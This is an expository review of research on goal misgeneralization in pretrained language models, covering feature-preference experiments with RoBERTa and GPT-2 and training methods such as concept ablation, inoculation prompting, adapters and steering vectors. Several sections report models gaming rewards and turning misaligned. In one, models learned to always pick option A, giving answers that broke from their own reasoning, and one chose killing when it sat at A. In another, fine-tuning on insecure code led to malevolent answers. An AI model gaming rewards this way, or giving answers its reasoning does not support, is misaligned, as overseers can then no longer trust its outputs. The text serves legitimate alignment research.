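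Video games can provide data in which one scene allows many tasks. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes SIMA, a project to train agents that follow instructions in commercial games and research environments, chosen for their broad range of open-ended interactions. Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) present a successor for virtual worlds in *SIMA 2*. In an open-ended game, a player standing in front of a tree might chop it down, climb it or walk past, so the task is hard to infer from the scene. Games also make the swapped-instruction test easy to run, because a researcher can save the game and restart it from the same moment with each instruction.

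## Ambiguous training in pretrained networks

Most of the game agents started from random parameters, so they had to learn to detect the coin and how to act on it in the same training run. A pretrained network can detect many things before it receives any reward. A language model, for example, picks up grammar, facts and writing styles as it learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a particular task with labelled examples or reward. If two features coincide during fine-tuning, the network may already be able to detect both, and the training data don't determine which one it will use.

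*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) offers a simple way to think about this case. The paper constructs language models that mix several policies, each with its own behaviour. Reinforcement learning should increase the share of the policies that earn more than the average on the training tasks. An idealized version, simpler than any real training run, is

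$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar R)\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{w_1(t)}{w_2(t)}=\frac{w_1(0)}{w_2(0)}\,e^{(r_1-r_2)t}$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of policy $i$, $r_i$ is its expected reward in training, and $\bar R$ is the average reward of the mixture. If two policies earn the same reward, the ratio of their shares never changes. A network that starts out nine times as likely to follow the first as the second stays that way. If a few training examples favour the second policy, its share grows slowly until the network almost always follows it.

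Real networks share parameters between policies, so the formula can't be exact. But it suggests that pretraining matters a great deal when later training is ambiguous.

### Grammar against surface features

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured the effects of pretraining on RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They pretrained 12 versions, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also used the public version, which had learned from about 30 billion words.

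Each network then learned to sort sentences into two classes. In one task, every training sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" (the grammatical feature) and contained the word "the" (the surface feature). Sentences in the second class had neither. The network could classify every training sentence correctly using either feature. Looking for any word ending in "-ing" would not work, because other verbs could have that ending too. Each test sentence had only one of the two features. Pairing four grammatical features with five surface features gave 20 such tasks.

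The researchers scored each network from −1, if it always followed the surface feature, to 1, if it always followed the grammar. If the two classes of sentences are equally large and a network follows the grammar in a share $q$ of each, its score is $2q-1$. In that case, a score of 0.6 means that the network follows the grammar in 80 per cent of the sentences.

They first checked, on unambiguous tasks, that each network could learn to use each feature. Most did so almost perfectly, even after little pretraining, though two of the grammatical features required about 100 million words. But when the features coincided, the networks pretrained on up to a billion words mostly used the surface feature. Only the public version often used the grammar, and it still followed the surface feature much of the time. The networks therefore needed far less text to learn to detect a grammatical feature than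 to prefer it. Similarly, the CoinRun network had a coin detector but still ran past the coin.

The researchers also replaced a small part of the training data with sentences that separated the two features. These sentences serve the same purpose as distinguishing levels in a game.

| Words in pretraining | Share of separating sentences at which grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Change still incomplete at 1% |
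| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partly there at 0% |

In the pairing of irregular past-tense verbs with capitalized titles, the public version needed 0.1 per cent, or 10 sentences in 10,000. The versions pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 1 per cent.

The results also depended on the surface feature. Most networks did not rely on sentence length, even when no training sentences separated it from grammar, but they relied much more on capitalization than on grammar. The public version was the only one that usually relied on grammar rather than on the presence of "the".

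These networks differ in more than the amount of text. The researchers used smaller networks for the smaller collections of text, and the public version was trained on news and web pages as well as books and Wikipedia. The public version is also a single network, so the comparison between 1 billion and 30 billion words depends on one pretraining run. *Think Twice* (2023), which studied question-answering models, likewise found that more pretraining data and more parameters usually reduced the reliance on misleading features.

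### How quickly a network can learn each feature

The amount of pretraining doesn't explain why a network ignores length but uses capitalization. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed predicting which feature a network will use from how easily it can extract each one after pretraining and how often the training data separate them.

To measure the first, they used minimum description length. Imagine sending someone the labels for a list of sentences, where each label records whether a feature is present. The receiver already has the sentences and trains a classifier on the labels that have arrived so far. The better this classifier predicts the next batch, the fewer bits the sender needs. Apart from the first batch, the total is

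$$\text{MDL}=-\sum_k \log_2 p_k(y_k\mid x_k)$$

where $p_k(y_k\mid x_k)$ is the probability that the classifier, trained on the earlier batches, gives to the correct label. A label that it can only guess costs 1 bit, and one that it predicts with 99 per cent confidence costs about 0.014. A feature that the network learns quickly therefore has a short description. Dividing the length for the unintended feature by the length for the intended one gives a ratio, which is above 1 when the intended feature is easier.

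The researchers generated 20 sets of sentences based on three grammatical rules and fine-tuned several language models to recognize grammatical sentences. One rule is that the word "ever" needs a negation in the right place. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" isn't, although it also contains a negation. A network could learn the rule or just look for "no" and "not". The researchers varied the share of training sentences that, like the second example, had the unintended feature but broke the rule. They recorded the smallest share at which the network recognized grammatical sentences almost perfectly.

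Higher ratios went with smaller shares in three pretrained language models, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was the easier of the two features, networks learned to use it even if no training sentence separated them.

Lovering and colleagues measured each feature by training the whole network to detect it separately, which closely resembles the fine-tuning whose outcome they wanted to predict. Their result therefore shows that a feature the network learns quickly in separate training also tends to be the one it uses when it could use either. They add that they haven't shown that making a feature easier to extract would cause a network to use it.

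### When reward decides

These classifiers learned from labels. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the test with PPO, the algorithm that trained most of the maze agents. GPT-2 received the beginning of a film review and continued it. A second network scored how positive the text was, and the reward was

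$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}M(x+y) & \text{if the prompt has the intended feature}\\ -M(x+y) & \text{if it doesn't}\end{cases}$$

where $x+y$ is the prompt followed by the continuation, and $M$ is the score. The intended feature tells GPT-2 which of two goals to pursue, much as an instruction told Hill and colleagues' agent which object to find. An unintended feature of the prompt coincided with it in most or all of the training data.

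| Intended feature | Unintended feature | Ratio of description lengths | Share of separating prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Begins with a dash | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of 10 | Contains the word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" rather than "movie" | Begins with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Begins with a dash | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | None |

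The separating prompts had only the unintended feature. The last column gives the share of training prompts that had to be separating prompts for GPT-2 to earn high reward on new ones. Swapping the roles of the dash and the spaces changed this share from half to zero.

GPT-2 did worse on prompts with only the intended feature, which training never included. In most of the tasks where the intended feature was hard to extract, it handled these prompts badly even after training on many examples with only the unintended feature. For example, it learned that a dash alone didn't mean it should write positive text, but not that an even number of spaces did.

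In the task with the spaces, including many separating prompts could worsen the original behaviour. When they made up half the training set, only a quarter of the prompts called for positive text, and GPT-2's reward on those prompts fell sharply. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it learned to write negative text whatever the prompt was, which would be right for three-quarters of the training prompts.

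The researchers excluded training runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, so the results describe only runs in which training otherwise worked. GPT-2 is also small and old. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained ten newer models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

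### The answer is always A

Mishra and colleagues turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and put the correct answer at option A in all 1,266 training questions. A model could earn the reward by solving the problem or by choosing A. The test had 135 new questions with the options shuffled. For comparison, they also trained the same models on the same training questions with shuffled options.

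The training algorithm was GRPO, a relative of PPO without a critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

where $r$ stands for the rewards in the group. An answer becomes more likely if it earned more than the others. If all of them earned the same, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

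After training with shuffled answer positions, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters answered about 67 per cent of the test questions correctly. After training with the answer always at A, it chose A 99 per cent of the time and got 26 per cent right, about chance. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters got 82 per cent right after shuffled training and 31 per cent after always-A training. The Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters mostly kept solving the problems after always-A training, so size alone doesn't explain which models learned the shortcut.

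Some of the models that chose A could still do the maths. In one example, a model correctly worked out that one juice box costs 2 dollars more than another, but it chose A when 2 was option D. Mishra and colleagues counted how often a model reasoned correctly but chose the wrong option. For one count they used another language model as a judge, and for a stricter one they compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer.

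| Model | Judge, shuffled training | Judge, answer always A | Last number, answer always A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

A model that always chooses A is right on about a quarter of shuffled questions, so its rate can't go much above 0.75. By the judge's count, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model came close to that limit. The stricter count is much lower, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but both counts rose for all five models.

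The order of training may explain why the models' answers did not follow from their reasoning. In three stages of training, the models gave only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning, and finally reasoning followed by a letter. A small model can solve few word problems without writing out the steps, so in the first two stages choosing A was a much easier way to earn reward than solving the problem. By the third stage, a model that always chose A already earned full reward for its answers. The advantages from correctness were then zero, so training did not make the letter depend on the reasoning. Training models in the last format alone would test this explanation.

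The preference for A also appeared outside maths. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and logic, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model chose A 77 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent after shuffled training. The researchers then asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and through honest work. It chose killing in 84 per cent of 50 samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. Swapping the options is equivalent to moving the coin, and it shows that the model was following the letter. One question is only weak evidence about the model's values in general.

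Another 200 training steps with shuffled answers removed the preference in some models but not in others. Two of the three 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models still chose A on about 84 per cent of the questions outside maths. Brown and Young had found similar persistence in maze agents that trained on a second goal.

Always choosing A raises the question, familiar from CoinRun, of whether a fixed habit counts as a goal. "Choose A" is equally short whether described as a rule or as an aim, and following it takes no skill. The models could still do maths, but when their reasoning and answer disagreed, they were no longer using that skill to choose the answer. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about which feature the answers depended on, but weaker evidence about what the models were pursuing.

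### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. Shah and colleagues produced a case of goal misgeneralization this way by prompting the language model Gopher to evaluate expressions such as $x+y-3$ and ask the user for any value it didn't know. Every example in the prompt had exactly two unknowns. Gopher could therefore have learned either to ask for whatever was missing or to ask something before every answer.

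When an expression had no unknowns, the model still output a needless question, such as one about the value of 6. It could do the arithmetic, so the error presumably came from the task it had inferred from the examples. Including examples with no unknowns would have distinguished asking only when necessary from always asking, just as moving the coin during training distinguishes reaching the coin from reaching the end wall.

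*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested whether stating the intended task in words helps when a prompt's examples fit two features equally well. For language models that had not been trained to follow instructions, naming the intended feature didn't work well, but explanations or examples that separated the two features could. Like naming the feature, the fixed sentence about the coin was ineffective for the CoinRun agent.

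### Narrow training that spreads

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the two features and knew what to look for. With a pretrained network, training can also attach to a feature that nobody planned. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malevolent answers to questions unrelated to code. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this result and later ones, in which other researchers got the same effect from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for dangerous sports.

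Bad medical advice has at least two features: it is wrong about medicine, and it is what a malicious assistant might write. A network that had learned only to be wrong about medicine should answer other questions as before. The malevolent answers on other subjects show that training also strengthened something that is not specific to medicine.

Work on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in a task, gives better evidence about what that shared feature is. According to Riché and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to exploit such flaws also became misaligned in other ways. When the training prompts presented the exploits as acceptable, the models still learned them, but the misalignment elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The prompts changed what the exploits implied about whoever performed them, although the model was still rewarded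 for the same kind of act. This fits the proposal that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of author during pretraining, and that narrow training makes it more likely to imitate some of them.

A small agent has fewer connections between concepts than a pretrained network. Brown and Young's maze agents were drawn to circles after training on diamonds, but the two shapes look alike. Insecure code and malevolent advice have little in common on the surface, and only a network trained on a great deal of text could connect them.

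The connection doesn't establish that these models pursue harm as a goal. Riché and colleagues, for example, count an answer as misaligned if another language model rates it as coherent and sufficiently harmful. This measures the content of the answers, and a model could give harmful answers without following any plan.

### Removing a concept during training

If a network already represents the unwanted feature, researchers can try to stop training from using it. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues designed concept ablation fine-tuning to do this. Riché and colleagues describe the method as having four steps.

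1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and record how its activations change.
2. Find the main directions of this change. One way is principal component analysis, which looks for the few directions that account for most of the variation. Another is to use a separate network that breaks activations down into simpler features.
3. Collect the texts that most strongly activate each direction. A person or another language model reads them and picks out the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
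4. Fine-tune the original model again with these directions removed from its activations, and stop removing them once training is over.

Write $h$ for the activations at some layer, as a list of numbers, and let the columns of $Q$ be the unwanted directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The removal is a projection:

$$h'=h-QQ^{\mathsf T}h$$

Suppose there are two activations and one unwanted direction, $q=(0.6,\,0.8)$. If $h=(5,0)$, then $h$ extends 3 units along $q$. Subtracting $3q=(1.8,\,2.4)$ leaves $(3.2,\,-2.4)$, which has no component along $q$.

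The projection also changes what the network learns, because the training signal has to pass back through it:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=\big(I-QQ^{\mathsf T}\big)\frac{\partial L}{\partial h'}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $I$ is the identity matrix. The right-hand side has no component along the unwanted directions, so training can't lower the loss by making the earlier layers express the concept more strongly. The later layers also receive no information along those directions, so they can't learn to depend on the concept. If the training data fit two features and one of them lies in the removed directions, the network has to use the other.

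Concept ablation hides a feature while the network is still learning, whereas subtracting the cheese vector hid the cheese from a mouse that had finished training. Hiding the corner of the maze during training might produce a mouse that seeks cheese, even if no training maze separates the cheese from the corner. A person would supply the missing information by recognizing which direction represents the corner, much as a person's choice between two pictures guided the ACE agent in CoinRun.

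The equations also suggest two ways the method could fail. First, the network may represent the concept partly in other directions or rebuild it in a later layer. Second, the training signal has no component along the removed directions, so activations there could drift as a side effect of other changes. This drift would have no effect during training but could have one once the projection is no longer applied.

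Riché and colleagues tested the method in nine set-ups, with models from five families. In each set-up, the training answers had one trait that the model should learn, such as being in French, and one that it shouldn't, such as recommending dangerous sports. Concept ablation did worse on average than two methods that supply the unwanted trait during training.

That comparison doesn't establish how good the original method is, because the researchers changed it. They found the directions by training a model on separate data that showed only the unwanted trait, and let a language model choose among five directions in each of three layers. In several set-ups, they picked the best of three versions for the two main alternatives, but made no such selection for concept ablation. They also adjusted the training settings to make ordinary fine-tuning teach both traits, so the results don't show how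 often this happens without such adjustments.

### Supplying the unwanted trait

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that adding a single system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, to the training data reduces unwanted side effects. This seems odd, because researchers add a trait during training and the model learns less of it. For a model trained on dangerous sports advice, the prompt might be "You give dangerous extreme sports advice." Developers leave the prompt out when people use the model.

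Riché and colleagues explain that the prompt already accounts for part of the training data, so training needs to change the model's parameters less in that direction. This is close to blocking, in which rats learned little about a light because a noise already predicted the shock. The prompt corresponds to the noise. Once the prompt makes dangerous advice likely, training has little error left to correct for that trait, while the error from other traits, such as answering in French, remains.

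If the explanation is right, the method should fail when the prompt can't produce the trait, and it did. In one set-up, the researchers trained a Llama model on French text in a cipher that shifted each letter by an amount depending on its position in the word. They wanted the model to learn to answer in French without learning the cipher, although every French word in the training text was enciphered. Describing the cipher in the prompt didn't help, because the model couldn't write in it on request.

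Their own method, which replaces the prompt with an adapter (a small set of extra weights), did work. The researchers trained an adapter on other text in the same cipher, then kept it attached and unchanged while the model learned from the French data. After they removed it, the model answered in French and didn't reliably use the cipher.

Two controls support the explanation. An adapter with random weights did no better than ordinary training, and one trained on an unrelated trait suppressed the unwanted trait much less than the right adapter did. In most set-ups, attaching the right adapter also lowered the error at the start of training. On average, the adapters balanced keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one better than the earlier methods did, but the uncertainty across the nine set-ups is too large to say by how much.

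The adapter still needs data that separate the two traits. It is trained on text that shows the cipher without the French, and the main training data lack such examples. This text can come from a different source, though, and in six set-ups text from elsewhere worked about as well as data matched to the task.

Another weakness of inoculation prompts is that they are present throughout training, so they become one more feature that coincides with the unwanted behaviour. Riché and colleagues found that related prompts could bring the behaviour back, even ones that negated the original, such as "You do not give dangerous extreme sports advice." The models seem to have linked the behaviour to the prompt's words or form more than to its meaning. Hill and colleagues' agents made a similar mistake with "not" when they went to the teddy. The simplest version of the adapter left no such triggers in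 three set-ups, probably because nothing resembling the adapter remains in the finished model.

### Steering vectors in language models

In 2023, Turner and other members of the maze project applied their method to language models and called it activation addition. They subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt, such as "Hate" from "Love", and added the difference to the model's activations while it generated text.

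Later work applies the idea to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which researchers can compute automatically from a plain-language description of a trait and then use to strengthen the trait, monitor it, or keep fine-tuning from instilling it. Persona vectors are meant to work in any conversation, unlike the cheese vector, which worked only in mazes with the cheese in nearly the same place.

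To keep a trait out of a model, researchers add the trait's vector $v$ to the activations $h$ at one layer throughout fine-tuning, as $h+\alpha v$, and stop adding it afterwards. This is the same idea as an inoculation prompt, but with a vector instead of words.

Riché and colleagues needed several steps to build a reliable vector. They had GPT-4.1, another language model, write 50 questions and five pairs of system prompts. In each pair, one prompt asked for the trait and the other for its opposite. For each pair and question, the model to be steered wrote ten answers under each prompt. A judge kept the coherent answers in which the first prompt had produced the trait and the second hadn't. The vector is the average difference in activations between these two groups of answers.

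The procedure assumes that prompts can produce the trait. The researchers had chosen three of the traits because prompts couldn't produce them. For these, the filter left too few pairs of answers to use, so they kept the pairs with the largest differences. Steering with the resulting vectors worked in two of these three set-ups, which was better than inoculation prompts did. Across all nine set-ups, steering was among the best of the earlier methods. A strength of $\alpha = 5$ worked better than $\alpha = 1$.

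These results concern what a model learns when researchers steer it during training. They don't show how reliably a steering vector changes the behaviour of a model that is already trained, which is what the maze researchers tested.

As with the maze, one can ask whether a persona vector changes what the model wants or what it perceives. The vector comes from the difference that a system prompt makes, so adding it may act much like adding the prompt, and the model would then behave as if someone had told it to be malicious. But the model's own answers also contribute to the difference, so the vector doesn't reflect only the instruction. One could test whether the vector acts like a prompt by adding it and asking the model what instructions it had received, though its answer would be only weak evidence.

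### Which findings carry over

Several findings from the small agents recur in pretrained networks, and a few don't.

| Finding in small agents | In pretrained networks |
|---|---|
| Training on coinciding features can produce reliance on the wrong one | Repeated with labels, with reward and with examples in a prompt |
| A few separating examples can be enough | Repeated, with needs from 0.1% to 50% depending on the features |
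| Easily learned features tend to win | Repeated, but pretraining changes which features are easy |
| A feature that already explains the reward blocks others | Similar effect from inoculation prompts and adapters |
| Earlier preferences survive later training | Repeated in some models, while others recovered |
| The same training can produce different preferences | Repeated, with large differences between some seeds |
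| Features with short descriptions win | Contradicted in some grammar tasks |
| Adding a steering vector does almost nothing | Contradicted for character traits |

The first contradiction is with Scimeca and colleagues' image classifiers, which tended to use features with short descriptions. The RoBERTa network with the most pretraining usually classified sentences by the form of the main verb, even though "contains the word 'the'" is a far shorter rule. A description that is long for a person, or for a network with random parameters, may be short for a network that has already learned grammar. The features alone are therefore not enough to predict which one a pretrained network will use.

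The second contradiction is probably less deep. Adding the cheese vector gave the mouse information about cheese it could already see, whereas most language models start with little malice or flattery in their answers, which leaves plenty of room to add some.

These experiments leave some findings from small agents untested. Mishra and colleagues used GRPO, which has no critic, so their models couldn't develop the split found in CoinRun, where the critic valued the end wall while the actor ran right. None of the language experiments has a counterpart to the keys that agents kept collecting after the keys stopped being useful, and none selects its training examples by regret. No experiment rewards a pretrained network with image input for reaching an object and then moves the object.

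The share of separating examples would be the easiest thing to study next. Mishra and colleagues put every correct answer at A, so they had no separating examples. Shuffling the options in 2 per cent of the maths questions, or about 25 of the 1,266, would show whether the share that made a clear difference in CoinRun also makes one in a language model.
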